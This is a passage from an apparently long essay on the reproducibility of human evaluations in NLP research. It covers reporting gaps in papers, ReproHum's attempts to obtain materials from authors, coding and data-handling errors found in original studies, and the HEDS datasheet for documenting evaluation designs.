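The coders deliberately gave credit for any information about an item without judging whether it was sufficient, so "students" would count as information on evaluators' background even if the authors said nothing else about them. This raises the figures, but the coders also lowered them by marking a detail as absent when it did not apply or when the authors had not taken the step. Only 6 per cent of papers mention removing unreliable data, probably because most teams removed none. The reader of a single paper can seldom tell whether its authors skipped a step or forgot to mention it.

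Agreement between coders was modest. On five test papers, three of the coders gave the same answer as the two lead coders on 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions (κ = 0.51). The other 19 per cent corresponds to about four details out of 20. Even if a coder had missed a detail in every one of these cases, the median would rise only from 7 to about 11, still short of the expected 15. Coding errors could change individual percentages noticeably, but they are too small to explain the gap.

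### Whether reporting has improved

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cover a longer period. They used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They define a task as one set of people following the same instructions on the same data. About half the tasks evaluated system outputs. Most of the others produced datasets, for example by labelling posts as hateful or harmless.

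| Detail given | 2018–2021 (% of tasks) | 2022–2025 (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines sufficient to repeat the task | 20.1 | 39.8 |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5 | 68.4 |
| Annotators per item | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Items per annotator | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Whether annotators received payment | 37.5 | 63.3 |
| Exact rate of pay | 18.1 | 31.8 |
| Annotators' training | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| Annotators' education | 22.2 | 47.0 |

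Papers came to report most details more often. The main exception is the number of annotators per item, which a team repeating the evaluation needs in order to know how many judgements each score is based on. Some of the improvement may reflect a change in who the annotators are, since authors who recruit doctors, for example, have an obvious reason to mention the doctors' education. Crowdworkers' share of the tasks fell from 47 to 25 per cent, while the share done by other specified groups, such as students and hired experts, rose from 32 to 53 per cent.

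The model extracted details about as reliably as human coders. On a test set of 41 papers, it matched the agreed human labels 79.9 per cent of the time, and two people coding independently matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time. Reliability varied by detail, with a Krippendorff's α between the model and the agreed labels of 0.78 for the rate of pay but only 0.43 for guidelines. The rise in reported pay is therefore better supported than the doubling in published guidelines, although a constant error rate could not produce a rise by itself. The absolute levels may also be too high, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", and authors who mention annotation there may describe it more carefully than others do.

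In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist. Authors answer questions about their data, annotation and the ethics of their work. To see whether the checklist changed reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the authors had reported. They fitted a trend to the scores from 2018 to 2021, then tested for a jump in 2022 and a change in the trend afterwards.

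Scores rose steadily before 2022, modestly that year and more slowly afterwards, so the analysis gives no evidence of a large immediate effect. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because it followed a similar checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had used in 2021. It may also have narrowed the gap in scores between conferences. Papers at EMNLP, another large NLP conference, scored well throughout, while those at ACL's main conference and its North American counterpart started lower and caught up. But the analysis covers only four years on either side of the change and has no comparable group of papers without a checklist, so it is unclear whether reporting would have levelled off sooner without the checklist or kept rising at the old rate.

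More recent data also suggest that reporting has levelled off. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a language model labelled all 1,891 long-text papers with human evaluations from 2023 to 2025, and the frequency of reporting stayed about the same. This comparison covers only the details that the model could extract with reasonable accuracy, which excludes guidelines. The paper also criticises checklists because authors fill them in themselves and reviewers rarely audit the answers. Reporting has attracted little attention even from specialists in evaluation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 192 papers on evaluation methods from the ACL's archive and found that only 17 dealt with reporting.

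Authors who evaluate systems consistently report less than authors who build datasets. They more often omit how they recruited, paid and trained people, and how they controlled quality. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' regression, the purpose of the annotation was a much better predictor of whether authors reported quality control than the year of publication was. Reporting scores for both kinds of task levelled off at about the same time, so the growing number of system evaluations doesn't explain the slowdown after 2022.

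Nobody has established why the gap exists. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that researchers who publish system papers may often rate the outputs themselves without saying so. Another likely reason is that reviewers examine annotation closely in a dataset paper because it is the main contribution, whereas a human evaluation may take up only one paragraph and one table in a paper about a new system. The averages for all tasks give too favourable a picture of the studies that ReproHum's laboratories try to repeat.

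### A smaller share of papers with human evaluation

Human evaluation has become less common in research on long texts. The counts in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* imply that 61 per cent of long-text papers included one in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025. The number of such evaluations still rose, from 573 in 2024 to 872 in 2025, because the number of long-text papers more than doubled. Language models selected the papers, and when people checked 356 of them, 72 did not belong. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the drop in 2025 is large.

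Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found a smaller decline over a longer period. In their sample of 3,334 papers on text generation, the share with human evaluation fell from 51 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2025. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, which suggests that LLMs are replacing human evaluators.

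The evidence that LLM judges are replacing human evaluation is mixed. After controlling for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with LLM judges were 1.28 times as likely to include a human evaluation as those without. They conclude that wider use of judges does not mean that judges are substituting for people. That seems too strong, because authors who care about evaluation may use both methods while others who would once have recruited a few students now use only a judge. The regression can't separate these groups, but it does show that the two methods often appear together, in some cases because authors need human scores to check the judge. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* reports no obvious improvement in how authors describe the human evaluations they use for this purpose.

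### What a repeat team would have to guess

Most papers report only the name of the criterion, the number of items evaluated, the number of evaluators and the average scores. If the summarisation study had done the same, a team repeating it would have had to fill in the rest. To see how often this happens, Belz and colleagues took 20 papers at random for *Non-Repeatable Experiments* and looked for details of the 26 experiments in them. They used only public information, including supplementary files and linked websites.

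The instructions were the hardest part to find. Belz and colleagues could tell for only 3 of the 26 experiments whether evaluators had received instructions or worked examples beyond the basics, for only 5 whether they had seen a definition of the criterion, and for only 2 whether they had practised. A team repeating the summarisation study would have to guess whether the students had practised, whether they had to read the whole article first, what separated a 3 from a 4, and whether a false statement should lower the score for informativeness.

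Other surveys give higher figures for instructions, largely because they use a different standard. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, counted papers whose authors released their guidelines. They found candidates by searching for words such as "instruction" and "screenshot", so they may have missed some.

| Survey | Papers from | What counted | Share |
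|---|---|---|---|
| Belz and colleagues | 2018–2022 | Clear whether evaluators had instructions or examples | 3 of 26 experiments |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2020–2022 | Released guidelines | 30% of 677 papers |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2018–2025 | Guidelines sufficient to repeat the task | 34% of 2,667 tasks |
| Howcroft and colleagues | 2000–2019 | The question put to evaluators | 35% of 478 assessments |
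| *Illusions of the Gold Standard* | 2024–2025 | Any description of the guidelines | 52% of 284 papers |

Even a team that has the instructions may not know how the original evaluators understood them. Ruan and colleagues collected 227 sets of guidelines, and trained students checked them for eight kinds of defect. They found at least one in 77 per cent of the guidelines, most often an ambiguous definition of the task or an unexplained rating scale. One set asked crowdworkers to choose the better of two image captions, where "better" meant more "descriptive and/or figurative". An evaluator who prefers plain description and one who prefers metaphor could both follow that instruction and choose different captions, so a team repeating the study with the same wording could get a different result.

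The students agreed fairly well on the defects (κ = 0.72), but the study did not test whether defective guidelines lead to less reproducible scores. Some defects, such as failing to mention privacy, probably make little difference to the ratings. The figure of 77 per cent therefore measures how common possible problems are, not how many results they affected.

Information about evaluators is often just as incomplete. Belz and colleagues could determine the type of evaluator in 14 of the 26 experiments and the evaluators' expertise in 10. "Three annotators" could mean three crowdworkers, three doctoral students or the paper's authors. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, 13 per cent of the papers that gave any background information reported using authors as evaluators. Authors may recognise their own system's style and hope for a particular result, so replacing them with strangers could change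 the ratings. A team repeating an experiment that used crowdworkers would also need to know the rate of pay and the entry requirements, since both can affect who accepts the work.

The total number of items is usually available, but the number each evaluator judged often is not. Belz and colleagues found the total for 22 experiments and the number per evaluator for only 13. If three people judged 170 summaries, each may have rated all 170, which gives three ratings per summary, or about 57, which gives one. A team repeating the experiment that guessed wrong would collect three times as many ratings as the original team, or a third as many. It also needs the summaries. If the original team did not publish them, the new team would have to run the old systems again on a new sample of articles, and any difference in scores might then come from the new texts.

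The last guess is about aggregation, the step from individual ratings to a published score. If three students rate a summary 4, 4 and 2, the average is 3.3, a majority vote gives 4, and a discussion might end in a 3, so two studies with identical ratings could publish different scores. Only 30 per cent of the papers in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* explain how the authors dealt with disagreement. Majority voting was the most common method among these, followed by averaging and discussion. Different handling of split votes may also explain why one repeat of Gu and colleagues' study seems to have had far more ties than the other.

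Belz and colleagues also checked whether the authors had published both the outputs that evaluators saw and the form or interface they used. Only one of the 20 papers provided both, and three others provided one of the two. With so small a sample, the true share providing both could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. However, Belz and colleagues had already estimated the same share, 5 per cent, for a larger set of 116 papers before they began writing to the authors.

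## Asking authors for the missing details, and the errors that came to light

Few evaluations could be repeated from public information alone, so ReproHum's organisers had to ask the authors for the missing details. They explained in *Information for authors of papers that we would like to reproduce* that they needed 15 to 20 papers, and that two partner laboratories would repeat at least one experiment from each. Most authors never answered. Those who helped gave the organisers access to the files behind published results, and these files contained errors.

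### From 177 papers to 15

In July 2022 Belz and colleagues searched the ACL's online archive for papers that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants". They covered the ACL's main conference and its journal, *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL), from 2018 onwards, and found 177 papers. After reading them they dropped 61, mostly because the paper did not report a new human evaluation of system outputs. According to *Non-Repeatable Experiments*, they excluded only six papers because repeating the evaluation would have meant paying evaluators more than about $2,000, and another nine because the study followed people over time or needed specialists such as doctors.

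Of the 116 papers that remained, fewer than 5 per cent, so five at most, gave enough public information for a repeat. The organisers therefore wrote to the authors of all 116 and asked for four things:

- the system outputs that the evaluators saw
- the form, document or interface that the evaluators filled in
- the number and type of evaluators
- the total cost of the study

They normally wrote to the first author and sent up to two reminders, at least a week apart. A research assistant sent the first two emails and a professor sent the third, which brought only a few more replies. When an address no longer worked, they looked for a newer one in the author's recent papers, and if that failed, they tried the next author. They found a working address for all but one paper.

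| Stage | Papers | Share of the 116 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for a repeat | 116 | 100 |
| An author replied | 45 | 39 |
| The author could supply the main materials | 20 | 17 |
| All the listed details were known | 15 | 13 |

Of the 45 authors who replied, 16 could not send the outputs or the interface, and eight stopped answering before sending what was needed. Another sent enough information, but the organisers left that paper out because its systems detected changes in language use over time and its evaluation was too different from the others.

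The 20 remaining papers contained 28 experiments. For all but two of these, the organisers had to ask the authors further questions, usually several times. Eight experiments, from five papers, were still missing details afterwards. In some cases nobody could establish how many people had taken part, whether they had to be native speakers, or even which outputs they had judged. That left 20 fully described experiments from 15 papers. ReproHum's researchers usually quote this result as 13 per cent (15 of 116 papers).

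Belz and colleagues also report that for 17 per cent of papers (20 of 115, excluding the one they left out), authors sent enough information to start a reproduction. The 13 per cent figure counts only papers with no known gaps. Even that figure may be too high, because a new team with every detail on the list might still be unable to recreate the experiment.

The organisers also learned from corresponding with authors that the "expert annotators" described in several papers were graduate students or colleagues. A team relying on the paper alone might have recruited professional linguists.

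Good reporting reduces the need for such questions but does not remove it. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a ReproHum repeat of Vamvas and Sennrich's evaluation of a method for finding omissions and additions in machine translations. Although Vamvas and Sennrich had described their experiment precisely, the repeat team ran into difficulties and finished only because the two gave them a lot of help.

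### Why so few authors could help

Some authors replied but couldn't provide the materials, most often because they had done the work in a previous position, usually as graduate students, and the files had been lost. Some authors in commercial research groups couldn't share their materials for business reasons. The other 71 didn't reply, for unknown reasons.

In *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, Reiter (2023) blames the culture of the field. He suspects that many authors see papers as "CV enhancers" and lose interest in them after publication. That may be true of some, but the figures don't show which authors were unwilling to help and which were unable. An author who has lost the files has little reason to say so, even after three emails. Emails sent to an old university address may also go unread without bouncing, and some authors may not want two other laboratories to repeat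 their evaluation.

Requests for computer code have had similar results. For *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018) asked for the unreleased code behind papers from the ACL's 2011 and 2016 conferences. They received it in 17.8 per cent of cases for the 2011 papers and 36.2 per cent for those from 2016. Authors who declined gave much the same reasons as ReproHum's correspondents: they had changed jobs, lost the files or worked for a company that did not allow sharing.

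ReproHum's success rate of 17 per cent is close to the rate for code that was six years old, although the papers it asked about were all under five years old. In ReproHum, 61 per cent of authors never replied, compared with about 36 per cent of those Wieling and colleagues asked for 2011 code and about 23 per cent for 2016 code, by their own counts. Part of the gap may come from how the two teams asked. Wieling and colleagues mentioned that one of them was a former president of the ACL, and they sent their reminder to every author of a paper instead of only one. Evaluation materials may also be harder to recover than code, since a web form on a crowdsourcing site can disappear when the account closes.

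In a smaller test, Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, tried to run the published code of eight randomly chosen papers from the previous year's EMNLP conference, and two worked. When they asked the other six papers' authors for help, four did not reply, one replied but had not solved the problem by the time Arvan and colleagues finished their paper, and one provided a fix. Eight papers are too few for a reliable rate, but the result makes it unlikely that the problem is limited to human evaluation. If lost files are the main cause, more persuasive emails would achieve little.

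### A controlled study with too few experiments

The organisers needed experiments that differed in one respect, such as panel size, but were otherwise reasonably similar for their controlled design. The experiments they had were too few and too alike for this. None of the 28 was known to have had a training session, for example, and only one had a practice session. Belz and colleagues therefore cut their long list of properties to three that they could vary and that earlier work suggested might matter.

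| Factor | Number of the 20 complete experiments in each category |
|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | One to five: 12; more than five: 8 |
| Difficulty of the judgement | Low: 7; medium: 7; high: 6 |
| Evaluators' training and expertise | Neither: 7; one of the two: 9; both: 4 |

The organisers assessed difficulty themselves, based on the task and the interface. The three factors have 18 possible combinations (2 × 3 × 3), and 20 experiments could not cover them all. The organisers therefore chose six, so that small and large panels each appeared equally often with each level of difficulty and with each level of training and expertise.

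This was a sensible way to use six experiments, but it would have given weak evidence about causes. Difficulty and training have nine combinations, so at least three were missing. Each pairing of panel size and difficulty also had only one experiment. If the small panel with the hard task had produced poor agreement, the reason could have been the panel, the task or something peculiar to that paper.

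Each of the three planned rounds would differ more from the original experiment than the last. An experiment that passed every round at the first attempt would be repeated six times. If the first two repeats were not close enough, two more would follow with more evaluators and an easier task. The experiment would continue only if the new repeats agreed with each other better than the first two had. The organisers hoped to find out how far they could change an evaluation before its results stopped holding, and whether more evaluators or an easier task could stabilise an unstable one.

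The organisers abandoned the plan while they were still setting up the first repeat studies. There were too few papers, and the answers they got kept raising new questions. Once they knew how many people had taken part, for example, they needed to know whether each person had seen the items in random order. Sometimes an author happened to mention an extra step that nobody would have thought to ask about, and the organisers had to change the repeat again. They then began to find errors in the original studies.

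Belz and colleagues considered several ways to keep the design. They could have started with three or four times as many papers, but the correspondence for 116 had already taken an enormous amount of work. Filling the gaps with guesses would have meant comparing unlike things, because each paper lacked different details. Correcting the errors would have made each repeat differ from its original in its own way, so it would no longer strictly be a repeat. They could also have designed new evaluations, but these might not have resembled the ones researchers publish. They decided to combine parts of these options by standardising and correcting existing studies, having two laboratories run each one, and comparing the two new sets of results with each other instead of with the original.

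### Errors in the code

The organisers needed the original outputs, forms, scripts and ratings to prepare the repeats, so they examined the six experiments, which came from five papers, far more closely than a reviewer would. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports 12 flaws, with at least one in every experiment.

| Type of flaw | Number of flaws | Experiments affected |
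|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inconsistent figures in the paper | 4 | 2 |
| Errors in code | 3 | 2 |
| Inappropriate exclusion of evaluators or ratings | 3 | 3 |
| Confusing form for entering ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Breach of research ethics | 1 | 1 |

Thomson and colleagues hide the identity of the papers by transferring most of the examples to an invented evaluation of basketball reports. One coding error occurred in a study where people marked factual mistakes in generated texts. In the invented version, an annotator finds four:

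| Report | Sentence | Text | Correct version | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 106 | 98 | Number |
| A | 1 | Friday | Thursday | Name |
| A | 2 | 23 | 21 | Number |
| B | 1 | Orlando Magic | Boston Celtics | Name |

A short program reads this list and stores the mistakes in a Python dictionary, which keeps one value under each label. Here, each label combines the report and the sentence. The program stores "number" for the first sentence of report A, then overwrites it with "name" when it reaches the wrong weekday in the same sentence. It ends up with three mistakes instead of four, and one wrong number instead of two. Adding the position of the wrong word to the label would fix the problem.

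The program gives no error message, and its totals look plausible. The bug also helps the systems that make the most mistakes, so it can hide the difference that the evaluation was supposed to measure. Suppose two systems each produce ten faulty sentences, and the first makes one mistake per sentence while the second makes three. The correct totals are 10 and 30, but the program would count 10 for both.

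Another error was in a command that prepared texts for crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers were to compare the outputs of a baseline and three other systems with texts written by people. The command should use a different file for each source, but it uses the second system's file for the third system as well. Anyone who runs it will show workers the second system's texts twice and none of the third's. The two systems would probably get similar scores, and a researcher might conclude that they were equally good.

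The original researchers told Thomson and colleagues that they had introduced the mistake after the experiment, while documenting their code for publication, and that the script used in the experiment did not contain it. If so, the published scores were unaffected, but a laboratory that used the public script would have evaluated the wrong texts and might have reported that the original result did not hold.

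Such mistakes are common in ordinary software. Thomson and colleagues cite a standard estimate of one or two defects per 100 lines in code that has not been rigorously checked, and few research teams have anyone review their evaluation scripts.

### How ratings were entered, and which ones counted

In one of the six experiments, evaluators rated every sentence of a text for fluency, coherence and informativeness. The form had one cell per criterion, into which the evaluator typed each sentence's score in order, separated by commas. For a text with two fluent sentences, the entry for fluency would be "2,2".

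Some evaluators typed two scores for a text with three sentences. An entry of "2,0" didn't show which sentence they had skipped, so researchers would have to discard both scores or risk assigning them to the wrong sentences. Evaluators who entered the right number of scores still had to count sentences while judging them, which made the task harder. Thomson and colleagues accept that this is closer to a flaw in design than in execution, but include it because it leads directly to wrong data.

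A different kind of flaw arose when researchers decided which ratings to discard. The clearest example comes from a seventh experiment, which was not among the six but which Thomson and colleagues include as an illustration. Its authors had four annotators rate each item and removed any rating more than one median absolute deviation from the item's median. To get the median absolute deviation, one takes each rating's distance from the median and finds the median of those distances. With invented fluency ratings from 0 to 2, the rule works as follows:

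| Sentence | Ratings | Median | Median absolute deviation | Range kept | Ratings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A, first | 2, 2, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Report A, second | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | None |
| Report B, first | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 and 0 |

Before the removal, the three sentences give 18 pairs of ratings by different annotators, and the two ratings match in four of them, or 22 per cent. The removal leaves ten pairs, including the same four matches, so agreement rises to 40 per cent although nobody changed a judgement. Oddly, the rule leaves the second sentence alone, where the annotators are completely split, and removes the minority ratings where the disagreement is milder. It can also change the scores, as in the first sentence, where the average rises from 1.25 to 1.67.

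The usual threshold is three median absolute deviations, which would remove nothing here. A threshold of one is far too strict because, by definition, up to half of all values can lie beyond it. Thomson and colleagues also doubt that it makes sense to look for outliers among four numbers. They discovered the rule only because they had the raw annotations and could not reproduce the published figures from them. The paper itself reported high agreement between annotators, which would have reassured readers.

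In one of the six selected experiments, the researchers excluded people whose answers seemed too far from what the researchers expected, but kept no record of which answers counted as too far. Belz and colleagues describe a case in which researchers checked only some participants and stopped those who failed from continuing, but kept the work they had already done. In another, the researchers calculated the final results using only the ratings of the participant they considered most experienced. Discarding careless work is often reasonable, but researchers who choose the rule after seeing the answers can end up keeping the evaluators who agree with them, even unintentionally.

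### Figures that do not match the data

Four of the 12 flaws were reporting mistakes. One paper stated that its authors had selected 50 items for each of two conditions, when they had selected 25 for each. A laboratory that followed the paper would have collected twice as many ratings as the original team. Another paper gave different percentages for the same system's performance in the text and in a figure. In a third case, the authors found the mistake themselves after ReproHum contacted them, which suggests that asking for data can be useful even before anyone repeats the study.

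*Missing Information* lists the problems with details that the later paper leaves out. Some of the wrong figures made systems look better or worse than they were. One team meant to show items in random order but applied the randomisation incorrectly. Another reported that all evaluators had done equal amounts of work, but the files showed very different amounts.

In a later case, two ReproHum laboratories repeated a study by Atanasova and colleagues in which three people ranked automatically generated justifications for fact-checking verdicts. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports that both laboratories also recalculated the original scores from the original raw responses, and that their results matched neither the published scores nor each other. The published scores may be wrong. But because the two laboratories got different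 scores from the same data, the calculation may instead include a choice that nobody wrote down, perhaps about how to treat ties.

The ethical flaw did not affect any result. One team had published the identification codes of its Mechanical Turk workers. Other people may be able to identify workers from these codes, even though they look anonymous.

### From one clean experiment to none

*Missing Information*, published in May 2023, describes one of the six experiments as free of the problems it lists, but *Common Flaws* reports at least one flaw in each of them. The difference is due to further checking. The earlier paper warned that the organisers were still finding problems, and Reiter wrote that same month that a partner laboratory had just discovered a flaw in the last experiment. *Common Flaws* also uses broader categories, which include confusing forms and breaches of ethics.

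The number of errors found therefore depends on how long people looked. Thomson and colleagues point to a similar pattern in medicine, where the anaesthetist John Carlisle examined trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. He found flaws in 44 per cent of the trials for which he had data on individual patients, and in 2 per cent of the others. Access to these data probably explains much of the gap, since many errors cannot be seen in a table of averages, but the two groups of trials may also have differed in other ways.

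This is also why peer review rarely catches these errors. Reiter points out in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* that reviewers usually have neither the code nor the raw ratings, can't try the form that evaluators used, and wouldn't have time to check these things if they could. Corrections after publication are also rare. Thomson and colleagues asked TACL's editorial office about errata and learned of only one from 2013 to 2022 that concerned a mistake in running or reporting an experiment. Most errors of this kind in TACL papers from those years have probably gone uncorrected.

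### How far the finding extends

All six experiments had flaws, but the sample is small. The experiments came from five papers, and two experiments by the same authors are likely to involve the same habits and scripts. Even if 45 per cent of papers had no flaws, a random sample of five would contain only flawed papers about one time in 20. On numbers alone, the result is compatible with slightly more than half of the papers in the field having a flaw, and also with all of them having one.

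The sample wasn't random, either. Thomson and colleagues stress that they selected the experiments systematically and did not look for bad ones. This is true of the search and the filters, but in the last step the organisers picked experiments to balance their three factors. This may have favoured difficult tasks and large panels over the quick ratings by three colleagues that are common in the literature, and complicated experiments offer more opportunities for mistakes.

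Selecting papers whose authors were willing to help probably had the opposite effect. These authors had kept their files, answered repeated questions and handed over material that could embarrass them. Reiter thinks it plausible that they care more about their research than authors who did not respond. Their papers had also appeared in two of the field's best venues. Evaluations whose files are lost are unlikely to have been run more carefully on average, but there is no direct evidence because nobody can inspect the missing files.

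The flaws also differ greatly in seriousness. Publishing workers' codes does not affect a ranking, and the script with the wrong file name apparently did not affect the published scores. The dictionary error and the wrong figures, however, could change which system appears better. Belz and colleagues considered that in some cases any conclusion from the experiment would be unsafe, but neither paper counts how many of the six main findings would change after correction. Reiter has guessed that a careful check of code and data would find fatal flaws in at least 26 per cent of NLP papers. He takes that number from Carlisle's rate for medical trials so unreliable as to be worthless, not from NLP data.

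The evidence is enough to conclude that errors in running human evaluations are common, even in leading venues and among cooperative authors, but not that most published rankings are wrong. When a repeat study disagrees with the original, a mistake in the original is therefore a realistic explanation, as is a different panel of evaluators or an unclear criterion.

### Why the papers stay unnamed

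Thomson and colleagues do not identify the papers in which they found flaws. They asked the authors, including those of the seventh experiment, whether they could cite the papers. Three were happy for them to do so, two were not, and one didn't mind. Naming only the papers whose authors agreed would have helped readers work out the others, so they named none. They also argue that most researchers probably make such mistakes at some point, and that singling out a few would suggest otherwise. The authors concerned were among the 13 per cent who had opened their work to inspection, and those who ignored the emails ran no risk of exposure. If helping ReproHum had led to public criticism, even fewer authors might help next time.

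These are good reasons, but anonymity has drawbacks. Readers of the five papers can't tell that some of the figures are wrong, and may go on citing them or comparing new systems with them. Outsiders also can't check how serious the flaws were. Reiter himself argues that scientists must correct errors once they find them, but with the papers unnamed, correction depends entirely on the original authors.

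ReproHum has been more open about the repeats themselves. In their 2024 overview, Belz and Thomson name every original study, having obtained the authors' agreement to use the experiments. They also say that they doubt the accuracy of Atanasova and colleagues' published scores. Readers can learn from a note on a specific result which number to be careful with, without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

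## The ReproHum procedure for repeating an experiment

ReproHum's partners agreed on shared instructions for repeating an evaluation, which they call the common approach. Without them, it would be unclear whether a different result came from the evaluation or from how the laboratory repeated it. *Missing Information*, by Belz and colleagues, gives a short version. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023), published a few months later, adds rules about whom a laboratory may contact. The version in the 2025 overview is nearly the same, but adds instructions for handling unclear details.

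### From the plan to the report

A laboratory first plans a run as close as possible to the original and checks that it has all the materials. Loakman and Lin (2024) report in *ReproHum #0087-01* that, before they began their repeat of Atanasova and colleagues' study of fact-checking justifications, the organisers had sent them a guide to the common approach, the original paper and dataset, and documents with the original authors' clarifications. If anything is still unclear, the laboratory asks the ReproHum coordinator. The coordinator either gets an answer from the original authors or works out a sensible design, which every laboratory repeating that experiment then uses.

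Laboratories do not write to the original authors, because the organisers have already collected everything the authors could provide and want to take up as little of their time as possible. Laboratories also may not discuss their repeats with each other, because their results would no longer be independent. For example, if two laboratories were repeating the summarisation study and one mentioned that its students were giving almost every summary a 5, the other might explain the scale more strictly to its own students.

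Once the plan is ready, the laboratory applies to a research ethics committee, and it may not start the study without approval. If the original evaluators received money, it also sets the new evaluators' pay by a common procedure for fair pay. In two repeats, this meant taking an hourly rate based on wages in the evaluators' country and multiplying it by the expected number of hours:

payment = hourly rate × expected hours

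Loakman and Lin paid the minimum that ReproHum had set for Britain, a living wage of £12 an hour, which came to £15 for a task of about an hour and a quarter. For its repeat, *With a Little Help from the Authors* recruited students in Germany and paid them €18 an hour, 150 per cent of the German minimum wage, which came to €180 for about ten hours.

The pay rule puts fairness ahead of exact copying. The original study behind the German repeat paid about $30 an hour, considerably more than the new evaluators earned. If an original study paid crowdworkers very little, evaluators in the repeat would earn more. Either change in pay could affect who accepts the work and how carefully they do it.

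The laboratory then records the design in a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), and lists the results from the original paper that it will try to reproduce. After that, it runs the study exactly as the datasheet describes. Listing the results in advance makes it harder to pick out the ones that happened to agree. Still, in the first batch of repeats, some pairs of laboratories chose different results from the same experiment, so their findings could not be compared.

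The final report describes the original experiment and every known difference in the repeat, then shows both sets of results side by side, along with the QRA++ measures. The organisers recalculate these measures for their annual overviews so that a laboratory's own calculations do not affect the comparison.

### What the datasheet records

Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, took the idea for HEDS from standard forms for documenting datasets and machine-learning models. Many of the questions come from Howcroft and colleagues' survey of two decades of evaluations. The form has five parts:

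- the paper and any public materials
- the systems, including their task and languages
- the sample of outputs, the evaluators and the experimental design
- the quality criteria and how evaluators judged them
- research ethics

Researchers complete the fourth part once for each criterion. The second version, which Shimorina and Belz (2022), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, published a year later, has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 about each criterion, so a study with three criteria needs 80 answers. The summarisation team's answers to some of the questions would look like this:

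| Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many outputs per system do evaluators judge? | 40 |
| What training or practice do they get? | One page of instructions with two worked examples |
| What definition of the criterion do they see? | How well a summary covers the main points of the article |
| How many values does the scale have? | 5 |
| Do they see outputs from one system at a time or several? | One |
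| How do the responses become a score? | Mean of the 120 ratings for each system |
| What type of quality is it: correctness, goodness or a feature? | Goodness |

A criterion is a matter of correctness if one can say in general what a perfect output would be. For grammaticality, it would be a text without grammatical errors. For goodness criteria such as fluency, one can only say which of two outputs is better, because a text without disfluencies might still be less fluent than another. A feature is a property that is not always desirable. A more specific text, for instance, may be better for one purpose and worse for another.

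All participants in the 2021 ReproGen shared task completed the first version of the sheet, as did the researchers who wrote the original papers offered to them. They found most of it straightforward but a lot of work. They had trouble with the question on statistical power, since few NLP researchers had calculated it before, and with the questions on quality criteria. The organisers found the completed sheets useful for listing differences between an original study and its repeat. But Shimorina and Belz point out that the work mostly benefits later researchers, so authors have little reason to do it unless a conference requires it. They planned a shorter version that would take half the effort.

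### Version 3.0

The third version is longer. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, drew on several years of repeats and concluded that many questions asked for too much at once. The old question about the type of evaluator, for example, covered expertise, payment and acquaintance with the researchers, and asked for all further details in a single text box. The new version asks four separate questions:

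- Are the evaluators experts in the subject?
- Do they receive any form of payment?
- Did the authors know them beforehand?
- Are any of the authors among them?

Belz and Thomson likewise split the question on statistical power into the method, the result and the code. They also separated agreement between evaluators from evaluators' consistency with their own earlier judgements. They list 13 added questions about the experiment and three about each criterion, but each question is narrower, which makes it harder to leave out part of the answer. In another question, researchers match their name for a criterion to one in the QCET taxonomy, the proposed standard set of criteria.

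A web page replaces the old Google form. It opens a new tab for each criterion, counts blank and contradictory answers, and saves the datasheet as a file that other programs can read. A script turns the file into an appendix for a paper. Ideally, researchers would complete the form before collecting data and submit it as a preregistration, a dated record of their plan. They would change it only if something unforeseen happened, such as an evaluator dropping out.

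### Complete answers that remain unclear

A completed datasheet can still be unclear to the team repeating the experiment. Belz and colleagues report in *Missing Information* that authors could believe they had covered everything HEDS asks for when their descriptions were too general to rule out a misreading. The organisers still had to confirm their reading of the paper with the authors.

If the summarisation team had written that "three students rated each summary", readers would know the number of ratings per summary, but not whether the same three students rated everything or different summaries went to different groups of three from the six. The author knows which is true and may not notice the ambiguity. Belz and colleagues suggest having someone outside the team fill in the datasheet from the paper, to see where they get stuck. This seems a better test than rereading one's own answers,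 but it takes more time.

Version 3.0 splits questions into narrower ones. This mainly prevents omissions, and a short answer to a narrow question can still be vague. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem but do not remove it. HEDS gives meaning preservation as an example of a criterion that concerns only the content of a text. Yet in the 2025 overview by Belz and colleagues, one table lists the meaning-preservation experiment by Reif and colleagues under form and another lists it under content. This is probably a slip, but the team that made it includes the designers of HEDS.

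### Finding substitute evaluators

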